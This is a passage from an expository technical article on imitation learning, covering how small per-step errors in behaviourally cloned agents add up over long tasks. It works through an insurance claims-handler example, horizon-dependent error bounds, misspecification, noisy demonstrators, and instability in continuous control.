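# Small losses of behavioural fidelity and the usefulness of imitation-trained agents

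## What does it mean to copy a person closely, and why might "nearly" not be enough?

In imitation learning, a builder records an expert at work and trains a computer agent to do what the expert did in each situation. Suppose an insurance office trains an agent on the files of a skilled claims handler. On files outside the training set, the agent matches her choice 99 times in 100 when deciding which document to ask for next, whether to send an inspector, or how much to offer. If settling a claim takes 40 such choices, the agent will depart from her practice about once in every two and a half claims. An agent that matches 99 percent of an expert's choices may be about 99 percent as useful as the expert in some jobs, but it could be far less useful in others.

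### The basic terms

The claims handler is the *demonstrator*, the person (or other expert) whose recorded behaviour the agent learns to copy. She need not be the best possible handler. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. The handler has a policy even if she could never write it down. For example, when a claim involves a burst pipe and has no photographs, she might ask for photographs nine times in ten and send an inspector one time in ten. The agent also has a policy, and training is meant to bring it close to hers.

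*Behavioural cloning* is the simplest way to do this. It trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists the steps as collecting demonstrations, choosing a type of model, choosing a formula that measures the difference between predicted and actual actions, and fitting the model. The procedure does not reward a good settlement. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) uses a formal set-up that gives the learner no reward information, only the demonstrations.

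*Fidelity* is how closely the agent's choices match the demonstrator's in the same situations. It can be measured in several ways, which can give conflicting results. The agreement rate is the share of choices that match, here 99 in 100. *Log loss* is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to what the demonstrator did, and it penalises confident misses heavily. If the model gave her action a probability of one half, the loss for that step is 1 bit; at a probability of 0.99 it is about 0.014 bits, and at one in a thousand about 10.

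The *error rate per step*, written ε, is the probability that the agent departs from acceptable behaviour at one step. It differs from both measures because the agent can disagree with the handler without making an error. If the handler asks for the receipt first and the agent asks for the photographs first, nobody is worse off. The agent can also match the handler and still make an error. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that demonstrations are often imperfect, so even a perfect imitation can perform badly.

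It is also possible to compare whole runs of a task. The number of steps in a task is its *horizon*, written H. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, measure the gap between copy and expert with the Hellinger distance D. To compute it, take every possible run, find the difference between the square roots of its probability under the two policies, square that difference, add up the results and take the square root. For any score r between 0 and 1 that grades a finished run, they give the guarantee

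average r of the copy ≥ average r of the demonstrator − D.

A distance of 0.05 over whole claims thus lowers the rate of successful settlements by at most five percentage points, which makes "nearly" good enough by this measure. But the insurance office has measured only single choices, and a small difference at each choice can produce a large distance between complete runs.

The office's 99 percent comes from an *open-loop test*, which compares predictions with recorded actions. In such a test, the handler reached every situation through her own earlier choices. In a *closed-loop test*, the agent acts and must continue from the results. If it doesn't request a police report on Monday, it faces a file without one on Friday, and her records may contain no such file. The robotics survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a slightly misaligned grasp, which produces camera images unlike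 any in the training data, and concludes that low imitation error does not guarantee closed-loop success. When one mistake leads to situations where further mistakes are more likely, the result is *compounding error*.

### Language models as copies

Training a language model begins with behavioural cloning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Rohatgi and colleagues explain why this is a special case of behavioural cloning: the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and each action changes the situation by adding that token to the end. The demonstrator is then everyone who wrote the text, so "the same choice as the demonstrator" is a looser idea than it is for one claims handler.

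Copying people was common in machine learning well before chatbots. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) argued that it was already a dominant way of training, though few researchers described it that way. His examples were object recognition systems, which copied human labellers, and translation systems, which copied human translators. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, similarly describes most of the techniques in modern AI as ways to harness the intelligence of a predictor trained on a very large corpus.

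Today's leading agents, however, are no longer trained only by imitation. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes the usual sequence as pretraining, then supervised fine-tuning on chosen examples, then reinforcement learning. In the first two stages, the model learns to imitate a fixed set of data. In the third, it produces its own attempts, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Reinforcement learning has become a large part of the training effort. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, designed the training of its model MAI-Thinking-1 around steady gains over many thousands of reinforcement learning steps.

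Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, although that is the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with about the same pretraining loss. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An agent can evidently become much more useful without getting better at imitating human text. A hypothesis about imperfect copies therefore applies most directly to agents that only imitate, and less to agents also trained with reinforcement learning.

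### The hypothesis

The worry about "nearly" can be set out as an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training leaves a small gap between the agent and the demonstrator.
2. A mildly impaired person, such as someone slightly drunk or short of sleep, resembles an agent with such a gap.
3. Mildly impaired people lose much of their usefulness on complex tasks.
4. So a near-perfect copy is worth little until the gap almost closes.

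Premise 1 is the safest. Suppose that one of the policies the model can represent matches the demonstrator exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues, using a result of Foster and colleagues, state that behavioural cloning with log loss then achieves, with probability at least 1 − δ,

D² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where n is the number of recorded runs and |Π| the number of policies the model could represent. Ten times as many recordings cut the bound on D² tenfold, but no finite number brings it to zero. Often the supposition fails as well. The handler may go by something in a caller's voice that never reached the file, and then no policy that reads only the file can match her. This is *misspecification*, and it leaves a gap that more recordings of the same kind will not close.

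The comparison depends on Premise 2, which needs its own test because alcohol and training data may cause quite different mistakes. Premise 3 is a factual claim about people. "Mildly" here means that the person still performs most ordinary actions normally.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion does not quite follow. Suppose a claims handler is half as useful to the office when she is tired. We would then know how much usefulness is lost at one size of gap, but not whether halving the gap would recover most of the loss or hardly any of it, and the words "until the gap almost closes" depend on that. The opposite intuition is also plausible. A capable person with a slight fever still gets a good deal of work done, and an office would probably be glad to have such a person available at any hour.

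### Rare decisions

Another argument, about where the remaining errors fall, makes the conclusion more plausible. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written soon after OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3, Gwern Branwen (2020) asks what a model learns as its log loss falls. Branwen's rough figures, in bits per character of English text, are as follows.

| Log loss (bits per character) | What the model has learned |
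|---|---|
| 8 | Nothing: every character is equally likely |
| About 5 | How common each letter and the space are |
| 3 to 4 | Which words exist, with punctuation and plurals |
| Just under 3 | Which words tend to occur near each other |
| About 2 | Enough word order for sentences to start making sense |
| 1 to 2 | Passages that sound human for a few sentences |
| About 0.7 | Branwen's figure for human readers |

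A language model's early gains in prediction are large and come easily, but its text is still gibberish. The later gains are tiny, yet they make the difference between sense and nonsense. One of Branwen's examples is a sentence about a woman called Janelle, who ate some ice cream because "she" (or, wrongly, "he") likes sweet things. A model that gives the two pronouns equal probability has a loss of 1 bit on that word. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, the loss is about 0.014 bits per character, too small to notice even though any reader would notice the wrong pronoun. Branwen estimates that still worse lapses, such as a character who is alive in one sentence and dead ten sentences later, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

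Branwen then extends the point from text to conduct. Nearly everyone can walk down a flight of stairs or pick up a mug of tea without dropping it. People practise such acts constantly and differ little in how well they do them. The differences lie in rare and novel choices, which may take seconds to make but affect decades of a person's life. One bad decision among millions can put someone in prison. A small improvement in average decision quality may therefore be worth far more than its size suggests, if it comes from making those rare decisions better.

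At 99 percent agreement, the insurance office's agent gets 10 out of 1,000 choices "wrong". If all 10 concern the order of paragraphs in a letter, the office has lost nothing. But suppose that 20 of the 1,000 choices involve a possible fraud, and that all 10 mismatches are among them. The agent then fails on half of the choices for which the office most needs a skilled handler, and its agreement rate is still 99 percent. There is some reason to expect errors to cluster in rare situations, because these supply few examples to learn from, but this remains an assumption about any particular agent until somebody sorts its mistakes by how serious they are.

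Branwen had doubts about the wider thesis that a model which predicts text well enough must understand it. The thesis had always felt "too much like a magic trick". A model might learn only surface patterns and memorise more and more facts, without ever learning the underlying reasoning. GPT-3's results largely resolved these doubts.

The weaker part of Branwen's argument is the human benchmark, the claim that a model which predicted text as well as a person could replace people in any text-writing job. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) ran separate experiments to measure how often people guess the next token correctly and their perplexity (log loss in another form). People did consistently worse than quite small models such as GPT-2-large, which could not have replaced anyone at most writing jobs. So a model can lower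 its loss by learning surface statistics that people ignore and still miss the patterns that matter for work. Because log loss averages over both, a model can match a person's loss without being as useful.

Later models fit the idea that small reductions in loss can matter a great deal. By Pachocki's figures, GPT-3.5 had a log loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's current main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76, roughly a sixth below GPT-4, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. (These numbers are on a different scale from Branwen's.) But reinforcement learning also grew over the same years, and the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 shows how much it can add at constant loss, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from lower loss.

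There is less evidence about people. The essay *Scaling laws vs individual differences* raises a puzzle. The laws that relate a model's size to its loss would predict very small differences in intelligence between people, but the observed differences in what people can do are very large. Branwen's argument could explain this, since small differences in average prediction could coexist with large differences in achievement if they fall on the hard cases. This is only a possible explanation because it rests on an analogy between brains and language models.

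### Three meanings of "nonlinear"

People who suspect that small gaps are harmful often call the harm "nonlinear". The word has at least three meanings here, and they support different conclusions.

Harm may rise faster than the dose, so that doubling the impairment more than doubles the damage, as when a third drink does more harm than the first. This pattern counts against the hypothesis. If harm starts at zero and grows with the square of the gap between the agent and the person it copies, an agent with a tenth of the gap does a hundredth of the harm, and a near-perfect copy keeps almost all of its value. For the hypothesis to hold because of the shape of the harm curve alone, the first slight loss of fidelity would have to cause most of the harm.

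The hypothesis may mean that harm grows with the complexity of the task, even if the gap between agent and person stays fixed. At one departure per 100 choices, a ten-step form will contain 0.1 departures on average and a 500-step investigation will contain five, before any compounding. A task can also be complex because it requires the worker to keep several facts in mind at once, or because it gives no sign that anything has gone wrong until it is too late. On this reading, the hypothesis could be true of investigations and false of forms, and a single figure for the agent's worth would make little sense.

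An agent's ability can decline smoothly and still make the agent suddenly useless when it falls below a pass mark. The office accepts only agents that settle at least 95 percent of claims correctly, so one at 96 percent gets the job and one at 94 percent is of no use to it. In The Transcript Desk's edited interview *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*, Dubois similarly says that progress in AI felt sudden partly because reliability had crossed the point at which the tools became practically useful, while the work behind it reduced error rates step by step.

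The conclusion's wording, "worth little until the gap almost closes", fits the pass mark best. But the pass mark depends on the job as well as the agent. The *deployment threshold*, the lowest reliability at which using the agent is worth more than not using it, depends on the cost of a failure and the cost of checking the work. The same 99 percent agent could fall short of the threshold in an office that handles insurance claims for large commercial fires, but easily meet it in one that handles claims for cracked windscreens.

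## How do small errors add up over a long task?

Consider first a task that any single error ruins. An agent errs with probability ε at each of H steps, its errors are independent, and it cannot repair them. It finishes the task correctly with probability

(1 − ε)^H,

which is close to e^(−εH) when ε is small. At 1 percent per step over 100 steps, it succeeds about 37 percent of the time. At 0.1 percent per step, it succeeds about 90 percent of the time. What counts is the product εH, the average number of errors in a run. An agent that averages a tenth of an error per run usually succeeds, and one that averages five errors succeeds less than once in a hundred runs. If every departure from the handler's practice ruined a claim, the insurance office's agent would settle 67 percent of its 40-choice claims correctly.

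By this arithmetic, the gap has "almost closed" when the error rate per step, ε, is well below 1/H, where H is the number of steps, so longer tasks require lower error rates. An error rate of 1 percent is tolerable for a ten-step form, which the agent completes correctly 90 percent of the time. In a 1,000-step investigation, an agent with an error rate of 0.1 percent succeeds only 37 percent of the time.

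The formula also depends heavily on errors being independent. Suppose the agent makes no errors on nine files in ten, and errs at 10 percent of the steps on the tenth. Its average error rate is still 1 percent, but over 100 steps it now succeeds on about 90 percent of files instead of 37 percent. To predict the success rate, we therefore need to know both the average error rate and whether the errors are concentrated in a few files.

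### A walker who never gets back on the path

In most jobs, the part done well still has some value, so it is useful to count lost steps as well as ruined runs. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the loss from imitation errors can grow with the square of the number of steps, H. If the copy departs from the demonstrator with probability ε, averaged over the situations the demonstrator visits, and the loss from a bad step is at most 1, then the copy's extra loss over the whole task is at most εH².

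To see where the square comes from, picture a walker following a narrow path for H steps. At each step he slips off with probability ε. Once off, he never gets back, and every step off the path costs 1. By step t he has slipped with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^t, which is at most εt. Adding this up over all the steps gives

average steps lost ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + H) = εH(H + 1)/2 ≤ εH².

One factor of H comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of steps that an error spoils. The exact sums are as follows.

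| Error rate per step | Steps in the task | Runs with no slip | Steps lost on average | Steps lost if each slip cost one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 |
| 1% | 1,000 | under 0.01% | 901 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90% | 5 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 37% | 368 | 1 |

(The walker loses 37 steps in 100 and also completes 37 percent of his runs without a slip. The two figures agree only because εH happens to equal 1.)

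A general bound has to allow for this walker, because an error rate measured on the demonstrator's recordings doesn't cover situations she never reached. Ross and Bagnell therefore had to assume the worst about every step after a slip. Foster and colleagues point out that in some tasks with only three possible states, the loss matches the bound up to a constant factor, so nobody who knows only ε can improve the bound by more than that.

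As long as εH is small, the loss grows with the square of the horizon H but only linearly with the error rate ε. Cutting ε from 1 percent to 0.1 percent over 100 steps reduces the loss from 37 steps to 5, and a further tenfold cut would reduce it to about half a step. So on a long task, a slight loss of fidelity already causes a lot of the damage, though not most of it.

### What recovery changes

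The walker is an extreme case because he never recovers. Now suppose that at each step off the path he gets back with probability r. In the long run he must leave the path as often as he returns to it. If p is the share of time he spends off course, then (1 − p)ε = pr, which gives

p = ε / (ε + r).

With an error rate ε of 0.01 and a recovery rate r of 0.5, he is off course about 2 percent of the time. This rises to about 17 percent when ε is 0.02 and r is 0.1. Slower recovery accounts for most of the increase. Doubling the error rate alone would raise the share to about 4 percent, while lowering the recovery rate alone would raise it to about 9 percent. The average spell off course lasts 1/r steps, so it grows from two steps to ten.

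Recovery also keeps the loss from growing with the square of the task length, H. Over a task much longer than 1/r steps, the walker loses about pH steps, so the loss grows in proportion to H. If he starts on the path and walks 100 steps, he loses about 2 steps on average in the first case and about 15 in the second, compared with 37 for the walker who slips at 1 percent and never returns.

An office needs to measure how quickly its agent detects its errors as well as how often it makes them. Two agents can have the same 1 percent error rate, but one that never detects a missing document could spoil many times as much work as one that detects it the next day.

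Foster and colleagues use a related quantity, the *recoverability* of a task, which is the largest loss a single wrong action can cause if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. When this loss is small, methods that query the demonstrator during training, such as DAgger, have error bounds that grow linearly with the horizon. But recoverability assumes that the demonstrator takes over, whereas r describes the agent. A skilled handler might repair a botched file in ten minutes, but an agent trained only on her clean files may never have seen a botched one, and its r could be close to zero on the same task.

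### Why training on whole runs can remove the horizon

Foster and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, behavioural cloning is much better suited to long tasks than the quadratic bound had long made it seem. Their argument also uses R, the largest total reward that a run can earn. R is 1 if the only reward is 1 for a correctly settled claim, and H if each step can earn up to 1.

The older argument combined two bounds. Training on n recorded runs reduces the average error per step to about log(|Π|/δ)/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the model can represent and δ is the allowed chance that the guarantee fails. The lost reward is then at most about RH times that error, or H² times when R = H. Neither bound can be improved in general, so Foster and colleagues instead compared whole runs from the start.

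Log loss makes this possible because a policy's log losses along a recorded run add up to the negative logarithm of the probability that it gives to the whole sequence of choices. Minimising the total therefore selects the policy that makes the complete recorded runs most probable. Standard statistics then gives the bound quoted earlier on D, the Hellinger distance between complete runs, and H does not appear in that bound.

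Small errors do more harm over long tasks, but training on long recordings also exposes them after fewer recordings, and the two effects cancel. Suppose a candidate policy has an independent 1 percent chance of disagreeing with a completely predictable demonstrator at each step. It matches every choice in a 100-step recording only 37 percent of the time, so its chance of matching ten such recordings is about 0.004 percent. Getting the same chance with 10-step recordings takes a hundred of them, which is also 1,000 recorded decisions.

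Foster and colleagues then turn distance into usefulness. For a deterministic demonstrator, one who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that

average reward of the demonstrator − average reward of the copy ≤ 4R·D².

With R = 1 and a distance of 0.05, the copy loses at most one percentage point, whereas the simpler guarantee that uses D itself allows five. The proof follows the chance that the two policies disagree anywhere in a run:

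1. If they agree at every step, they earn the same reward. A run with a disagreement costs at most R. So the lost reward is at most R times the chance of any disagreement while the demonstrator is in control.
2. Until the first disagreement, both policies have taken the same actions and reached the same situations. The chance of a disagreement is therefore the same whether the demonstrator or the copy is in control.
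3. For a deterministic demonstrator, this chance is at most 4D².

Step 2 deals with the problem that led to the square. The older argument had to count the errors the copy made in unfamiliar situations. Step 2 stops counting at the first disagreement and treats the whole run as a loss of R.

Together, these results show that the lost reward is at most 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n. With a million possible policies (|Π|), a 5 percent chance that the bound fails (δ), 10,000 recorded runs (n) and R = 1, the copy succeeds at most 1.4 percentage points less often than the demonstrator, whether the task has 40 steps or 4,000.

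This is consistent with the example of the walker. If he has a 1 percent chance of slipping at each step, he leaves the path in 63 percent of 100-step runs, so his D² is large and the theorem allows a large loss. The theorem implies only that he would slip less often if he had been trained on enough 100-step recordings. It does not keep the loss small for an agent whose error rate stays fixed when its owner moves it from 40-step claims to 400-step ones.

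### The conditions

The result depends on the assumption that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly (*realizability*), on the size of the total reward, and on whether the model uses the same parameters at every step. For a deterministic demonstrator and a fixed number of recordings, the bound on lost reward grows with the horizon as follows.

| | Same parameters at every step | A separate rule for each step |
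|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed limit | No growth | H |
| Each step can earn up to 1 | H | H² |

If each step can earn a reward and the steps share parameters, the total loss grows in proportion to the total reward available, so the fraction lost stays the same as the task gets longer. If each step has its own separate rule, a recorded run gives only one example per rule, and long recordings lose their advantage. No method that learns from recordings alone can then improve on the old quadratic growth in loss. Transformer language models share parameters across steps, so they fall under the first case.

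Demonstrators who vary their choices are harder to copy. For them, the guaranteed gap shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving it takes four times as many. How many more recordings are needed depends on a variance that measures how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the outcome. If the claims handler sometimes asks for photographs and sometimes for a receipt, and either works equally well, the variance is zero and the gap shrinks at the faster rate again. If her choices affect the outcome and every step can earn a reward, the number of recordings needed can grow with H² even when the steps share parameters.

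Training must also come close to the best possible log loss over the whole run. A shortfall of 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps adds up to 1, which makes the guarantee useless. The guarantee therefore has "no dependence on the horizon" only when the error over the whole run is fixed. If the error per step is fixed instead, the guarantee weakens as the run gets longer.

Continuous actions, such as steering angles, need separate treatment. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that log loss cannot work for them when the demonstrator and the environment are both deterministic.

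### The experiments

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on four tasks. In each, a trained network served as the expert, and they trained a fresh network of the same design to copy it. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average stayed at or below 1 for every horizon.

In Walker2d, an agent controls the joints of a simulated stick figure to make it walk to the right. As runs lengthened from 50 to 500 steps, the gap between the imitating agent and the expert stayed about the same in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider, an Atari shooting game. The researchers suggest that longer runs supplied more data, since n runs of H steps contain nH recorded choices.

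In the other two tasks, the gap widened with the horizon. It widened slightly in a driving game where a car changes lanes to avoid obstacles, and more in a language task where a small transformer had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. The researchers attribute the larger increase to longer strings needing a more complex policy. The size of the expert network's weights, their rough measure of complexity, also grew with the horizon. The theory removes only the effect of length, so the gap can still widen when longer tasks are also harder, as they often are.

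In Walker2d, the Hellinger distance over whole runs closely tracked a copy's usefulness, as measured by reward. For copies trained with log loss, the ordinary validation loss did as well. For copies trained with squared error, the whole-run distance still predicted reward well, but some copies with nearly the same validation loss had quite different rewards.

These experiments support the theory where its assumptions hold, and the researchers chose the set-up to make them hold. The copy had the same architecture as the expert, so it could in principle match the expert exactly, which no one can arrange when the demonstrator is a person.

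### When the model cannot represent its demonstrator

When a model cannot represent its demonstrator, the realizability assumption fails, though the assumptions that the reward has a fixed limit and that the steps share parameters may still hold. Hidden information, like the caller's voice, is one cause of this misspecification. Rohatgi and colleagues add that the model may be too small to represent everything people write, or that a developer may train a small model to copy a much larger one.

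They ask how much worse the trained model is than the best one available. Their guarantees have the form

D²(trained model) ≤ C · D²(best available model) + sampling error,

where the sampling error vanishes with enough data and C is an amplification factor. They prove that for ordinary next-token prediction C can grow in proportion to H. Suppose that the best available model is at a distance of 0.05 from the demonstrator and so loses at most five percentage points. Over 100 steps, training might select a model with D² a hundred times larger, which means a distance of about 0.5 and a possible loss of 50 points (leaving constant factors aside). A good model exists, unlimited data are available, and training still settles on a poor one.

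*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A model writes strings of H symbols, each a zero or a one, and has one adjustable number, θ, between 0 and 1. In a common context, it should choose each symbol by tossing a fair coin, but in a rare context, which comes up one time in H, it should write only ones. Raising θ makes ones more likely in both contexts, but much more so in the rare one.

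Setting θ = 0 is nearly ideal, because the model is then perfect in the common context and wrong only in the rare one, so D² is about 2/H. But log loss is lowest at θ = 1. Log loss adds up over symbols, and although the rare context comes up only once in H times, it then adds H badly predicted symbols, which affect the best θ more than all the ordinary strings do. At θ = 1, every coin in the common context has a slight bias, and over H tosses the bias adds up to a noticeable difference between whole strings. D² is about four times its value at θ = 0 when H = 100, and about 300 times when H = 10,000. Setting θ = 1 barely helps in the rare context, because the model writes a one there only 73 percent of the time and its chance of writing 100 in a row is negligible.

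In this example, unlike the walker's, no error leads to another, because each symbol is independent of the ones before it. The damage happens in training, when one parameter has to fit two kinds of case. Misspecification can therefore make performance worsen with length even when errors don't compound.

Rohatgi and colleagues also asked whether a better training method could avoid the amplification. In principle it could. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator, which compares candidate policies on entire runs, keeps C constant however long the task. But it requires a search over pairs of policies that is impractical for large models. They proved that any method which fits the model one step at a time must allow C to grow in proportion to H in the worst case. (In the task they built for this proof, the best model's D² is only 2^(−H), so the growth is in the ratio and the absolute error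 can remain tiny.)

They left open whether some other fast method could do better. Jiang and colleagues settled the question in November 2026 for a simple class of models that choose between two tokens using fixed features. They found an efficient method for which C grows only as √H. They also proved that, under a standard assumption about hard computational problems, no efficient method that must return a model from the same class can improve on that growth in general. At 10,000 steps, the factor on D² falls from the order of 10,000 to the order of 100. Since the guaranteed loss of reward scales with D, the factor on that loss falls from about 100 to about 10, though it still grows with the length of the task.

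These are all worst-case results, so they do not show how much errors amplify for a typical agent. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied imitators that could observe only part of what the expert saw. Its experiments suggest that misspecification is a more fundamental cause of error growing with the horizon than having too few samples. For experts with hidden information of this kind, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) derives a bound on lost reward that again grows with the square of the horizon.

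A model that cannot match a demonstrator's choices may still be able to learn what makes them good. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that can represent only the demonstrator's *value function*, the total reward to expect after each action, in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* This function can be far simpler than her policy, for example when she chooses among equally good options by a complicated habit. They proved that such an agent can learn to do nearly as well as the demonstrator if it can query her in situations that it reaches itself. No method can do this in general from recordings alone without enough data to cover either the full range of policies she might have or the states of the environment. So part of the loss from misspecification comes from trying to copy behaviour that doesn't affect the result.

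### When the demonstrator slips too

In the theory so far, the copy is meant to match the recorded behaviour. But people make slips, and an office would rather have an agent copy the handler's intended practice than her typing errors. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study a demonstrator who follows a good policy at each step with probability 1 − η and otherwise acts according to some noise. The copy has to match the good policy even though it is trained only on the noisy behaviour.

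They proved that the number of recordings needed can then grow in proportion to (1 − η)^−(H+2), even if the learner knows exactly what the noise is like. This is nearly the reciprocal of the opening formula. The chance that a recorded run contains no noise is (1 − η)^H, so the extra factor is roughly the number of recordings needed to get one clean run. Over 100 steps, noise of 1 percent multiplies the data needed by about 3, noise of 5 percent by about 190, and noise of 10 percent by over 46,000. On this reckoning, long tasks can be learned from recordings of a slightly careless demonstrator but not a moderately careless one.

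Their experiment used small transformers that add 31 numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, and write out the intermediate steps. With a clean expert, behavioural cloning learned faster than the alternatives. The researchers then corrupted the expert with probability 0.2 at each token, and after the first corrupted token they corrupted all the rest. Behavioural cloning now learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert. A method that queried the same noisy expert about the student's own attempts reached perfect accuracy.

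## When does a tiny error grow exponentially?

The claims handler usually picks from a short list of options, so a copy can often do exactly what she would have done. A driver's steering angle is a real number, so a copy's angle will always be slightly off, if only in the fourth decimal place. The log-loss guarantees count any mismatch as a full disagreement, so they are useless here. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, illustrate the problem with a learner that sees n exact values of an unknown function whose slope never exceeds 1. The learner can reduce its typical error to about 1/n, but its chance of an exact match on a new input stays at zero. Rounding every angle to a grid makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding error is itself a small deviation.

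Since small deviations are unavoidable in physical control, what matters is whether the system shrinks them or magnifies them.

### Stability with and without a controller

Suppose a robot's gripper starts 1 mm off its intended path, and each step multiplies the deviation by a constant. After 50 steps, the deviation is 0.005 mm if the constant is 0.9 and 117 mm if it is 1.1. If an imitation-trained agent adds a new 1 mm error at every step, always in the same direction, the gripper ends up less than 10 mm off with a constant of 0.9 and more than a metre off with 1.1.

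Greater accuracy helps little when deviations grow exponentially. If each step multiplies the deviation by 1.1, a copy that starts ten times closer to the path takes only 24 more steps to drift equally far from it. By contrast, for the agent whose every error ruins the task, a tenfold lower error rate allowed a task ten times as long.

Engineers call a system *exponentially stable* if the effect of any disturbance dies away at a geometric rate. To make this precise, take two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and inputs u and u′. The system is stable if there are constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, at every step t,

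|x_t − x′_t| ≤ Cρ^(t−1)·|x₁ − x′₁| + C·Σ ρ^(t−1−k)·|u_k − u′_k|,

where the sum runs over the earlier steps k. *Open-loop stability* means that this holds for the system alone, with the actions fixed in advance. *Closed-loop stability* means that it holds when a controller reads the state and responds to it, and u is then whatever disturbance comes on top of the controller's actions.

A system can have one kind of stability without the other. A broom balanced on a palm behaves roughly like x_{t+1} = 1.1x_t + u_t, where x is the tilt and u is the hand's correction. The broom falls if left alone, but the correction u_t = −0.3x_t lowers the multiplier to 0.8. A system with x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t settles by itself, but the misguided response u_t = +0.2x_t raises the multiplier to 1.1.

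Recordings of a skilled demonstrator may not show which response to a deviation is right. If an expert keeps x at zero throughout, the only recorded action is u = 0, which fits u = −0.3x and u = +0.2x equally well. An agent trained on these recordings can match every recorded action and still amplify its first small deviation.

### Exponential growth in a stable system

One might hope to be safe with a system that is stable both on its own and in the expert's hands. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this is not enough. They constructed a family of problems in which the system has both kinds of stability and the expert's actions vary smoothly with the state. From n recorded runs, a learner can reach an average error ε_n on the expert's own situations, and ε_n shrinks towards zero as n grows. But for every method that returns a "simple" policy, some problem in the family makes its extra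 cost in use at least

C₂ · min{1.05^H · ε_n, 1/(ML²)},

where C₂ is a constant, and L and M limit how steeply and how sharply the policy's average action can change with the state. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 at 50 steps, 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200 steps, until the loss reaches the cap on the right.

A simple policy, in their sense, depends only on the current state, has an average action that varies smoothly with that state, and adds the same kind of randomness, if any, in every state. A standard neural network trained with squared error roughly fits this description. The bound applies to any learning method whose only data are the recordings, including behavioural cloning and offline reinforcement learning, even if the method is also given the rule for scoring the task.

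The proof uses two systems that look identical in the demonstrations. In both, the state near the path has two coordinates, and the demonstrations there never include a deviation in the first, so they show how the expert responds to the second coordinate but not to the first. Let a be the copy's response to the first coordinate. Once the copy matches the demonstrations, each step multiplies a deviation in the first coordinate by 1.25 + a in System 1 and by −0.94 + a in System 2 (for one choice of the constants in the proof).

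| Copy's response a | Multiplier in System 1 | Multiplier in System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.25 (System 1's expert) | 0 | −2.19 |
| −0.16 | 1.09 | −1.09 |
| 0 | 1.25 | −0.94 |
| +0.94 (System 2's expert) | 2.19 | 0 |

A deviation shrinks only if its multiplier lies between −1 and 1. That range is 2 wide and the two multipliers always differ by 2.19, so whatever the copy does, one of the two systems magnifies its deviations by at least 9 percent a step. A small initial deviation is also unavoidable, because half of the runs begin with an action that depends on a complicated function that no finite set of recordings determines exactly.

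System 1 is stable without control, yet its multiplier is 1.25 at a = 0. Without control, a deviation in the first coordinate shifts the second, which then pushes the first one back. The expert's recorded actions cancel this push, which does no harm because the expert also corrects the first coordinate directly. The copy learns to cancel the push but cannot learn the correction, so deviations grow. A learner that did nothing would keep both systems stable, but it would not be copying the expert. A learner that knew how the system worked could rule out every policy that destabilises it.

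If the system is unstable without a controller, the result is harsher. The factor becomes 2^H, and it applies to every policy learned from recordings alone, including policies with a memory. (The number of state coordinates must then grow with the logarithm of H.)

Simchowitz and colleagues also trained networks on 8,192 recorded runs of such a stable system and let them act for up to 32 steps. As they trained an ordinary cloned network, its validation loss fell but it performed worse in use. Random actions led to larger deviations at first, but these didn't accumulate, and random actions eventually beat every learned policy. The system was built to be hard, so the result shows what can happen but is little evidence of how often it does.

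### Policies that escape

A policy can escape this construction by breaking any one of the three conditions for being simple. Suppose that every step multiplies a deviation by the same factor, either +1.1 or −1.1, and the copy has not learned which. A policy that alternates between the responses −1.1x and +1.1x removes the deviation within two steps, because one of the responses must cancel it. A policy with a memory can infer the sign from the result of its first action. A policy that picks one of the two responses at random has a 50% chance of removing the deviation at each step, but each wrong choice more than doubles it.

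More varied demonstrations can also help. If the expert keeps the system stable and its runs vary enough to cover the states near the path, the error bound for ordinary behavioural cloning grows only linearly with the horizon. Robot builders use practical versions of both remedies.

### Committing to several actions at once

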